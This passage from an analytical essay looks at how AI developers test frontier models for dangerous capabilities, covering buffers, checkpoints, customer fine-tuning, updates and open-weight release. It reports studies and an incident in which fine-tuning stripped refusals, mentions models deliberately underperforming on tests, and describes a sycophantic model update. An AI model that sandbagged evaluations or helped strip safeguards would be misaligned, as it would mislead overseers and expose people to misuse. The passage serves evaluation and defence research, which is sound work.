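| Alarm level | 15 hours | 6 hours |

M passes if the developer tests again in six weeks. With six months between tests, M is already above the alarm level, although its measured horizon is only a quarter of the threshold. The developer could test sooner, or try harder to elicit M's abilities to justify a smaller e. A factor of 2 isn't extreme, since the choice of harness changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of more than 2.7.

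The example treats the 10-hour measurement as exact, but real measurements are very uncertain. With the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older set. At that ratio, M's true horizon could be as high as 23 hours. Its highest expected horizon after six weeks would then be 60 hours, and M would fail even the short-interval test.

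The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November growth rate, a model would take almost nine months to get from 12 hours to 66. Uncertainty about a model's current level can therefore matter more than uncertainty about the next six weeks of growth.

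Such intervals widen when a model can do nearly every task in the set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was then using. A developer could not have used those tasks to show that a strong model was below a 40-hour threshold. METR's November figures come from new, harder tasks, but long tasks take a lot of work to calibrate. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work.

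Errors in the human times also affect the scale. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for them. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such a shift is a serious problem for a threshold that refers to real hours of work. It matters less if the developer defines the threshold relative to an older model on the same tasks, since an error that affects both models equally cancels out.

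### Estimating the largest expected growth

G should be the largest growth the developer considers plausible, but a trend line gives something closer to the average. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That is growth by a factor of 2.4, while even the November doubling time would predict only 1.6. Some of the jump may be measurement error. But if M's developer allowed for growth 1.5 times the trend, M's highest expected horizon after six weeks would rise from 26 hours to 39, just below the threshold.

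The trend has also become steeper. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growth of about 1.8 times in six months. A developer that still used that figure would plan for little more than half the growth that the November rate implies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that old growth rates are a poor guide partly because AI now speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings as capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But a developer can see its own evidence, and it would be reasonable to plan for the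 upper end of the range.

Growth in one field may be a poor guide to growth in another. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. A buffer for biological weapons therefore needs its own growth estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, did slightly worse than its predecessor on SecureBio's DNA-screening task.

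The same multiplier can also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model near the start of a range where difficulty barely rises could use up a threefold buffer with very little improvement. Today's leading models are well past this range, but tests in other fields may have similar ranges that nobody has looked for.

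These figures describe differences between finished models and may not hold within one training run. METR's trend follows the best public models by release date. Each new model may have a different base, more computation, better training data and a better harness, and the trend averages over these changes. Within a run, progress depends on what the developer is training the model on at the time. M might improve very little during the last month of pretraining, then gain more from two weeks of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks than the trend predicts for half a year. Or it might spend its last six weeks learning to format answers and gain almost nothing.

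The developer's own records would give a better estimate. If M's three predecessors gained at most 12 points on a test between the same stage of training and release, M's developer could start from 12 and add a margin for any stage that is longer or new. Three runs are a small sample, though, and a developer that has just changed its training method can't rely on them much.

### OpenAI's o1 in December 2024

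OpenAI (2024) made this argument for o1, an early reasoning model, without stating a buffer. It released o1 on December 5, 2024, with a system card that rated the model Low for cybersecurity and Medium for chemical and biological threats. In the section on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI described the tested model as "near-final" and warned that the product's exact scores might vary.

Two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the card that named two checkpoints:

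| Checkpoint | Tests |
|---|---|
| o1-near-final-checkpoint | Dangerous-capability tests and outside experts' attempts to find risks |
| o1-dec5-release | Refusals, jailbreaks, honesty of written reasoning, and performance in other languages |

The section said that the base model had stayed the same and that the later changes were small improvements in formatting and following instructions. OpenAI had therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" to the release.

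The cybersecurity results make this hard to accept as it stands. The near-final checkpoint did worse than o1-preview, the model it was meant to replace, on hacking puzzles and machine learning competitions.

| Test | o1-preview | o1, near-final |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, high-school level, 12 tries | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking puzzles, college level, 12 tries | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking puzzles, professional level, 12 tries | 16% | 13% |
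| At least a bronze medal in machine learning competitions, 10 tries | 37% | 24% |

OpenAI attributed the gap on the hacking puzzles largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. But instruction following was one of the things OpenAI improved between the near-final checkpoint and the release. The later training was small, as OpenAI said, but it addressed the weakness that had held the scores down. In the buffer condition, a small G does not help much if the same training also closes a large E. The card gave no figure for G or E.

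METR's own test of o1, also on an earlier checkpoint, suggests that the shortfall was large. After METR adapted its harness, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR still estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. If a model fails 60 tasks out of 100 and 42 of those failures are spurious, its real success rate could be from 40% to 82%.

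In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for testing a checkpoint weaker than the released model, for poor elicitation, and for including nothing in the card that clearly covered o1 pro, a more powerful version. Roon, an OpenAI employee quoted in the post, confirmed that the capability tests used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He added that such tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. That purpose makes the weaker checkpoint a bigger problem, because OpenAI's card described its results as a lower bound on risk and, as Mowshowitz replied, deciding that a model is safe requires an upper bound.

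Some of the criticism was mistaken. Mowshowitz thought that the refusal results came from the weaker checkpoint and that METR had probably tested the final model. OpenAI's later section and its description of METR's work contradict both guesses. He made these mistakes despite going through the card section by section, so the original labelling was inadequate.

Other critics objected that OpenAI had no consistent plan. A developer can test the final model, or test an earlier one and leave a buffer. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy only models that scored Medium or below, which seemed to require testing the deployed model. OpenAI tested an earlier one instead, without stating a buffer. But the framework also called for tests at each doubling of effective compute, so it was unclear whether every final model needed its own test.

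The decision to release o1 was probably still right. Only a High rating would have blocked it, and the cybersecurity rating was Low, two levels below that. The biology rating was only one level below High, but the evidence for it was better. Experts tried 34 scenarios for novel chemical and biological weapons on a version without refusal training, and rated none of the scenarios High. Better formatting is also unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of biology. Mowshowitz too would have been surprised by a High rating. He worried more that the same mistakes would one day lead a developer to misclassify a model that deserved one.

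OpenAI did better with its next model, o3-mini, whose card named both checkpoints from the start. According to OpenAI, only the outside experts' testing and two persuasion studies with human participants used the near-final version, and every other evaluation used the final one. This division is sensible because studies with people take longer to repeat than automated tests.

Even a test of the final model can go out of date. On December 17, 2024, OpenAI launched an improved version of o1, 12 days after the original release. The updated system card says that it does not cover the improved version.

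### Testing several snapshots

A developer can also test a range of versions and base its decision on the highest score. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with ordinary safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate, according to the model's system card. It ran each snapshot several times on tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Testing a mix of versions is useful because a helpful-only snapshot doesn't refuse, while the release candidate may be better with tools. A developer that takes the best score on each test might use the biology result from one snapshot and the hacking result from another. No single version has this combination of scores, but if all of the scores are below their thresholds, the developer has a strong argument that each tested version is below them too.

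Including the release candidate also makes the second premise much easier to defend. If all the snapshots come from before the final weeks of training, evaluators still need to add a buffer to the highest score to allow for later changes. Testing ten snapshots from the same early week would be little more useful than testing one.

The biology scores for Mythos 5.1 came partly from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2. The scores were probably the best evidence available, but a buffer was still needed because the final model had received more training, and its refusals made it hard to measure what that training had added.

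Relying on the highest score has a statistical side effect. Suppose five snapshots of M are equally capable, and each has a 50% chance of completing any one of 100 tasks. By luck, some will score above 50% and some below. The highest of the five will average about 56%, and the highest of ten about 58%. If the alarm is at 60%, luck alone will set it off more often as the developer adds snapshots:

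| Equally capable snapshots tested | Average highest score | Chance that at least one reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 56% | 13% |
| 10 | 58% | 25% |

The effect is smaller if the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If only a third of M's 100 tasks give mixed results, the typical chance variation drops from 5 points to about 3, and the highest of five snapshots averages about 53%.

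Picking the highest score from several snapshots makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so this bias does not weaken a conclusion that the model is safe. It can cause an unnecessary delay, and it makes comparisons unfair if one model's score is the highest of ten snapshots and another's comes from a single version. Retesting the highest-scoring snapshot and using the new result removes the bias. Averaging the snapshots would be a mistake because some of the differences between them may be real.

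### Choosing a strategy

Each strategy depends on a different assumption, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

| Strategy | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test the final model | Testers have enough time and can get past refusals | The launch date leaves a few days, or refusals hide the ability |
| Test an earlier version with a buffer | The developer can limit growth and the elicitation shortfall | Training produces a larger jump than expected, or the model is already close to the threshold |
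| Test a range and use the highest score | At least one tested version shows the full ability | Every snapshot has the same weakness, or the released version is stronger than all of them |

Testing the final model gives the most direct evidence and requires no estimate of growth up to release. But a rushed test of the final model can be less informative than a thorough test of a slightly earlier version. If a week of extra elicitation would double M's measured horizon, and that horizon grows by a factor of 1.3 in the six weeks before release, the developer would learn more from testing the earlier version thoroughly.

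A buffer works well for a model that is far below the threshold. As models improve, the gap becomes smaller than the buffer, and the developer then has to test more often or stop claiming that the model is below the threshold. In the 40-hour example, no test could show that a 20-hour model is below the threshold, because the elicitation factor alone raises its estimate to that level.

Testing a range of snapshots protects against an unlucky choice of version, and against missing a peak in capability partway through training. It doesn't protect against errors that affect every test. If the harness is poor, or every snapshot deliberately underperforms, even the highest score will be too low. Running the full set of tests on five or ten versions is also expensive, so a developer may test each one less carefully.

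Developers can combine the strategies. M's developer could run the slow tests and the studies with human participants on a helpful-only checkpoint six weeks before release, add a buffer for later growth in capability, and run a short set of automated tests on both that checkpoint and the final model. If the buffer allowed for growth of 1.3 times and the short tests suggest 1.6, the buffer is too small and the developer needs to repeat the slow tests. With o1, rerunning the hacking puzzles on the release checkpoint would have shown how much the better instruction following affected the score.

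The short tests have to measure something close to the danger in question, since a stable score on general programming wouldn't rule out a jump in virology skill. The developer also has to leave time to repeat the slow tests before launch. A developer that can't do so could release M with the safeguards required above the threshold and finish the tests afterwards.

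## Fine-tuning by customers and further training by the developer

A safety buffer allows for the capability growth a developer expects before its next test. After release, M can change in ways the buffer didn't allow for, because customers may fine-tune their own copies and the developer starts training updates. But while the weights stay on the developer's computers, the developer decides who may train M, can inspect the results and can switch off a bad version.

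### How a fine-tuning service works

The customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them, typically by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The customer then uses the copy through the provider's API and never receives the weights. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences against harmful fine-tuning, points out that the provider doesn't repeat the expensive reinforcement learning that taught the model to refuse. The provider implicitly assumes that the refusals will survive the customer's training.

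Some customers can start from a version earlier than the released model. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced a service that lets customers build on a pre-trained, mid-trained or post-trained checkpoint of Amazon's Nova models. According to AWS, they can also adjust safety settings and host the result privately on Amazon's service. A refusal test of the released Nova model is of little use for judging what a customer builds from the pre-trained checkpoint.

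OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service in May 2026, and active customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's schedule. Existing fine-tuned copies will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A newsletter, *Models are plateauing, Capabilities are becoming a commodity*, reports that Google is the only major lab still offering self-serve fine-tuning of a current proprietary model. Independent services are still available, including Tinker, whose first anniversary in October was marked by Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

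### Weaker refusals

Customer fine-tuning can weaken M's refusals, exposing capabilities it already has, or it can add skill in a narrow field. A helpful-only test largely covers the loss of refusals, but it doesn't cover added skill unless the testers have trained M in that field. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, its open-weight model, it removed refusals in one step and trained the model for biology and cybersecurity in others, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes.

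There is strong evidence that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an early experiment in which $0.20 of fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo more willing to help with bombs and malware, although the training data covered neither. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could also lose their refusals, and that three of the four OpenAI models they checked kept their general knowledge. A developer that sells fine-tuning should therefore treat the helpful-only score as an estimate of the capabilities some customers could get.

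Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave more toxic answers after training on an ordinary set of instructions. Harmfulness also varied between five copies trained in a similar way, so a test of one copy is weak evidence about another. Results for medical models, mostly built on open weights, are mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that medical training cut the safety score of one Qwen3 model from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of a larger one from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model was consistently safer than the model it was built from, while three others were less safe.

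A provider can check each fine-tuning job before giving the customer the fine-tuned model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI auditor that could examine the training data and compare the model before and after. It detected 56.2% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would flag about 6 of them, along with about 100 harmless jobs. Reviewing those roughly 106 jobs would be manageable, but about 4 attacks would still get through. The auditor also struggled with harmless jobs that slightly weakened safety by accident.

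### Knowledge that a safety-trained model seems not to have

Fine-tuning can also restore access to material that a model learned in pretraining but no longer produces. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, studied this with copyrighted books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their developers' services, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through Tinker, to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave them summaries of passages from other books and measured how much of each book's wording the models reproduced, counting runs of at least five matching words across 100 attempts per passage.

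Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of the wording on average, and never more than 26 words in a row. After training only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the three models reproduced an average of about 49% of books by other authors. About three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine, but the longest passages exceeded 460 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect. Training on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the fine-tuning text has to resemble text from pretraining.

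Meta published both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the two could be compared directly. The base model reproduced a great deal of text, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced almost none until fine-tuning restored most of this behavior.

This is a problem for testers who rely on counting refusals. When GPT-4o received the plot summaries, it wrote a plausible scene in its own words instead of refusing, and a tester could easily have concluded that it hadn't memorized the original. A safety-trained M might likewise give a vague answer to a virology question that its base model could answer precisely, so testing the base model is a useful check. It's unclear how far the analogy goes, since popular novels probably appear many times in pretraining data, while rare laboratory details may appear only once.

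The experiment also shows an advantage of keeping a model's weights private. Google's output filters still blocked some text from the fine-tuned Gemini model, which lowered some of its scores.

### Added skill

Companies pay for fine-tuning because it can make a model better at their own work. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters began with simple fine-tuning of commercial models. The models improved on the target tasks but got worse at others. If a customer fine-tuned M on data about laboratory work, M's general scores could fall while its score on the dangerous part of biology rose.

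AI can now do much of the training work. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters. Inkling prepared the data, compared training plans and fixed its own errors, finishing in 4 hours 17 minutes for $426. The company reports that the smaller model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15%. This is a modest gain for a small model, but a customer no longer needs a machine-learning team to attempt fine-tuning.

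### Whether testers should fine-tune for danger

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should train special versions for their tests. To find out how much M could help with a new biological weapon, for example, testers would train a copy to be as good at that as possible. Adler argued that companies that skip this step underestimate what their models could do. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and Adler found little public evidence that it was carrying them out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on early plans for dangerous-capability testing, recalled warning in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them.

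Another commenter replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, partly because people keep building better harnesses for it. Adler accepted this but pointed out that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Such versions also become products. For example, OpenAI's list of retiring models includes gpt-5.5-cyber-preview. The name could mean that the model had extra training in cybersecurity, that it refuses fewer requests, or both, and the earlier tests of GPT-5.5 would cover these two changes to different degrees.

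Companies hold back partly because of the work and expense. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem* discusses roon's explanation for the shortcuts in the o1 tests: fast progress means more test reports to write. The post takes this to mean that staff find the tests a nuisance and settle for a rough approximation. Task-specific training would add to the burden, since someone with expert knowledge has to write the training data. Computing may be the smaller part, as the $426 job suggests, though a leading model would cost far more to train than one with 4 billion parameters.

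Dangerous training data and a copy of the model trained on it are both hazards. Shevlane and colleagues compared some deliberate training of dangerous models to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. They thought such work might need very high security. A developer can more safely estimate part of the effect by training a copy on harmless related material, such as routine laboratory troubleshooting, and measuring how much its score rises. That increase would be a lower bound on what dangerous data could add.

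The other objection is that such a test is unrealistic, because no customer can make the specialised version if M's developer keeps the weights and sells no fine-tuning. OpenAI seems to partly agree. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a passage that mentions malicious fine-tuning as something to consider when a company shares a model's weights. OpenAI's decision to close self-serve fine-tuning strengthens the objection for its future models.

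It doesn't help a company that sells fine-tuning, though, because customers can train M in any field for which they have data. It also doesn't cover thieves, insiders or the developer's own specialised products. Adler's proposal therefore seems right for companies that sell fine-tuning and for any model worth stealing. For a weaker model that only its developer can train, a careful helpful-only test and a buffer are probably enough. Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile as elicitation, since it could bring out skills a model is deliberately hiding.

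### Updates by the developer

Most changes to a released model come from the developer. It can give the same base model new post-training, let the model think for longer, connect it to new tools, or train a smaller model on its answers (distillation). The smaller model may learn the original's skills without learning all of its refusals. Longer thinking can also improve performance, as GPT-5.5 Pro's higher biology score showed.

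Even versions with the same product name can behave differently. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) compared three dated releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that they differed in how often they tried to persuade users on harmful topics.

The best-documented case of an update going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began rolling it out on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic (too eager to please). It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

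OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company had made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The combined model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model.

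According to the same account, OpenAI tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks when the model was "potentially frontier", and tried to break the safeguards of frontier models and of products with risky new features. It published system cards for "big new launches". An update to the personality of a year-old model wouldn't clearly have qualified for any of these, and OpenAI hadn't planned to announce it.

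Sycophancy isn't a dangerous capability in the way that skill with weapons or hacking is, and nothing suggests that the update made GPT-4o better at either. The case is still relevant because how closely anyone examined the update depended on OpenAI's own description of it as subtle. OpenAI later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, that would mean running every test on every update, which no company could do, so developers need a rule for choosing which tests to run on each update.

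### What size of change should trigger a new test

Shevlane and colleagues suggested measuring a change by the extra training as a percentage of the original training, and by the improvement on key benchmarks. A large change could mean repeating the whole testing process, but they didn't propose a threshold for either measure. They also wanted developers to test any update that could increase risk before launching it, including access to new tools, which amounts to a trigger based on new uses.

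The amount of extra training is a poor guide to its effect, though it is easy to measure and the developer knows it before training starts. If M cost $100 million to train, a $426 fine-tuning job would add about 0.0004% to that cost, and far cheaper jobs have removed models' refusals. More thinking time and new tools can also change what a model does, even if they add no training.

Benchmark gains track capability more directly, because they can reveal an improvement whatever caused it. But a trigger based on them has to apply to each field separately. Suppose an update lowers M's scores on nine benchmarks by 2 points each and raises its hacking score by 15. The average of the ten falls by 0.3 points, so a rule based on the average would not trigger a test.

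Small updates can also add up. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. Suppose a 5-point rise in M's hacking score triggers the full tests, and each of five updates raises the score by 4 points. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, none of the updates will trigger the tests, even though the score has risen by 20 points. The developer should instead compare each update with the last version that went through the full tests.

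| Change to M | Extra training | Benchmark gain | New use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Catches only long runs | Catches it if a benchmark covers the skill | Usually misses it |
| Longer thinking time | Misses it | Catches it if the test allows the extra time | Usually misses it |
| A new tool | Usually misses it | Catches it if the test includes the tool | Catches it |
| Fine-tuning that weakens refusals | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

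None of the three triggers reliably catches weaker refusals. A short automated refusal test after every change to the weights would do so with little effort.

New uses are the hardest trigger to define, because a company could count almost any change as a new use, or almost none. Some changes in use also happen without the developer doing anything. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model might use other, later models as tools. But this is the only one of the three triggers that responds to a change in what M can access, and tools can greatly affect performance. Lorica cites the software company C3 AI, whose internal coding test involves a system that public training data doesn't cover. Looking up documents alone produced a pass rate of 11%, while leading models with agents and tools reached around 60%.

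### A small update that adds a tool

Suppose M's developer teaches M to run commands on a cloud computer, using a short round of fine-tuning that adds 0.01% to the original training. M's scores on general benchmarks change by less than a point. This update is too small to need a test by both of the 2023 measures. But M could previously only write attack code, and now it can also run the code, read the error and try again.

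What the developer needs to test depends on what the earlier testers did. If they gave a helpful-only version of M an equally good command line, their hacking result still applies. If they allowed only written answers, the hacking result is out of date, but the result for how much biology M can recall probably still applies. The safeguards need a new test either way, because a filter that checks M's replies may not check the commands it sends.

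A short test can show how urgent the problem is. Suppose a helpful-only M completes 6 of 50 hacking tasks without the tool and 20 of 50 with it. The rise from 12% to 40% is more than three times its standard error of about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the developer should run the full cybersecurity tests before launch. A rise from 6 tasks to 9 could easily be chance, and the testers would need more tasks to decide.

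Customers may well be able to connect M to their own computers through the API already, and the product team might object that the tool therefore adds convenience but no new ability. If so, the original tests should have included a command line, and the hacking result was already too low for customers who connected M this way.

The team could more reasonably object to testing every tool, since a calendar look-up doesn't need a week of hacking tests. M's developer could avoid most of the delay by testing M before its first release with more tools than the developer plans to offer, including a command line, web access and long-term memory, separately and together. A later tool that gives M no more access than those did would then need only the safeguard tests and a short check of M's abilities.

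## Releasing the weights

Publishing M's weights ends the developer's control over how people train and use it. Whoever downloads the files can leave out the filters, remove the refusals and teach M new skills without telling anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that the developer cannot recall the copies or make sure they all receive safety updates.

An incident in November 2026 shows how little protection an open-weight model's refusals can provide. An intruder replaced the copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that the computing company Prime Intellect was serving to customers. For about two days, the company instead served a publicly available copy from which someone had removed the refusals. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* compares the two copies. On one set of 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 98 to 1, and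 on another set of 240, they fell from 198 to none. Scores on two capability benchmarks were unaffected, so customers who checked only the quality of the answers would have had little reason to notice.

### The worst version an outsider could make

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can modify it first, so the version that matters for the release decision is the most dangerous one that a capable outsider could realistically make from the weights. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer tries to build that version and test it before release. The developer removes the refusals from a copy of the model, trains it further in a dangerous field, gives it good tools and then runs the usual capability tests.

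Suppose M's developer has set a threshold of 60% on a virology test and gets these results:

| Version of M | Score |
|---|---|
| As released | 8% |
| Refusals removed | 49% |
| Refusals removed, trained further in biology | 56% |
| The same, with web search and laboratory software | 63% |

M would have scored 11 points below the threshold in a helpful-only test without tools. It crosses the threshold only when the testers combine everything an attacker could add.

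The result depends on which attacker the developer assumes. A developer that assumes a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars will miss what a well-funded group could do. But a government that could train an equally good model from scratch gains little from M. The most relevant attackers are in between, with the resources to improve a strong model but not to build one.

Attackers can also keep working on downloaded weights for years, whereas a safety buffer for a hosted model only has to last until the next test. Over those years, tools improve and computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a given attack halves every year, one that costs $8 million at release will cost $1 million three years later. The developer should therefore assume a larger budget than today's attackers are likely to have.

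### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes the assumed attacker as a person or group with technical expertise who can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

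The team used the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has 120 billion parameters. Extra reinforcement learning made it refuse almost no unsafe requests, without lowering its general abilities. The team then trained one copy for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking, with a command line. It didn't try to maximise the model's ability to improve AI systems, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because it judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area.

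For biology, the researchers compared the result with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
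| Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

On the third test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. Testing only the released version would have missed this capability. The fine-tuned version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though it had been trained specifically for that skill. In SecureBio's separate tests, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

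The hacking results barely changed. Training raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and gpt-oss stayed below o3. On simulated networks, which require chaining many steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, that the model's earlier training had already targeted. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries may be practical on a private copy of the target but would probably attract attention on a live system.

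OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. o3 was below the company's "High" threshold, and fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally below o3, so gpt-oss should be below the threshold too. This argument depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3, and the margin in biology may have been narrow. A month earlier, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in that field.

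A determined attacker might do better than the researchers, who used fairly small training sets and simple tools. Their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. As with o1, the tests used a near-final checkpoint, but this time OpenAI described its abilities as similar to those of the final model.

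The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open-weight models it was compared with. Fine-tuned versions of those models would probably have scored higher, so the true difference was probably smaller than the table shows, which makes the conclusion more cautious.

The study is also relevant to Adler's argument that companies should train special versions of their models for testing. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, and specialist training added almost nothing in hacking. A helpful-only version with good tools may therefore reveal most of the danger of a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning. But this evidence comes from one model in 2025, and richer training data could change the result.

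### What refusals hide as models grow

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models of different sizes before and after removing their refusals. The team, from FAR.AI, used five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. For each version, they multiplied two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

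The safety gap is the difference between this product without safeguards and with them. For the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. Compliance changed enormously. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Taking 5% and 95% for both sizes gives a rough picture:

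| | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | About 0.5 | About 0.77 |

Someone who tested only the released versions would see almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest, because the increase appears only in the versions stripped of their safeguards. The Qwen models followed the same pattern, but one 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied fairly often even with its safeguards in place.

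Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a crude measure, especially for small models. The accuracy figure comes from the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that knew no biology, used this trick and complied 95% of the time would score 0.44, not far below the smallest Llama's score. The largest model's score of 0.81 is harder to explain this way.

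The two numbers also come from different questions, so the product is too high if the model is better at harmless questions than at the dangerous ones it agrees to answer. Stripping can also make a model's answers worse. One of the two removal methods made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller drops in larger models, but the other left their quality about the same.

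However, the researchers only removed safeguards and did not train the models to be better at biology or hacking. The gap therefore measures the capability that refusals hide, and an attacker might be able to make a more capable version. The results also come from only two families of models with ordinary refusal training, so they don't show what would happen to a model whose developer had tried to make its safeguards hard to remove.

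### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

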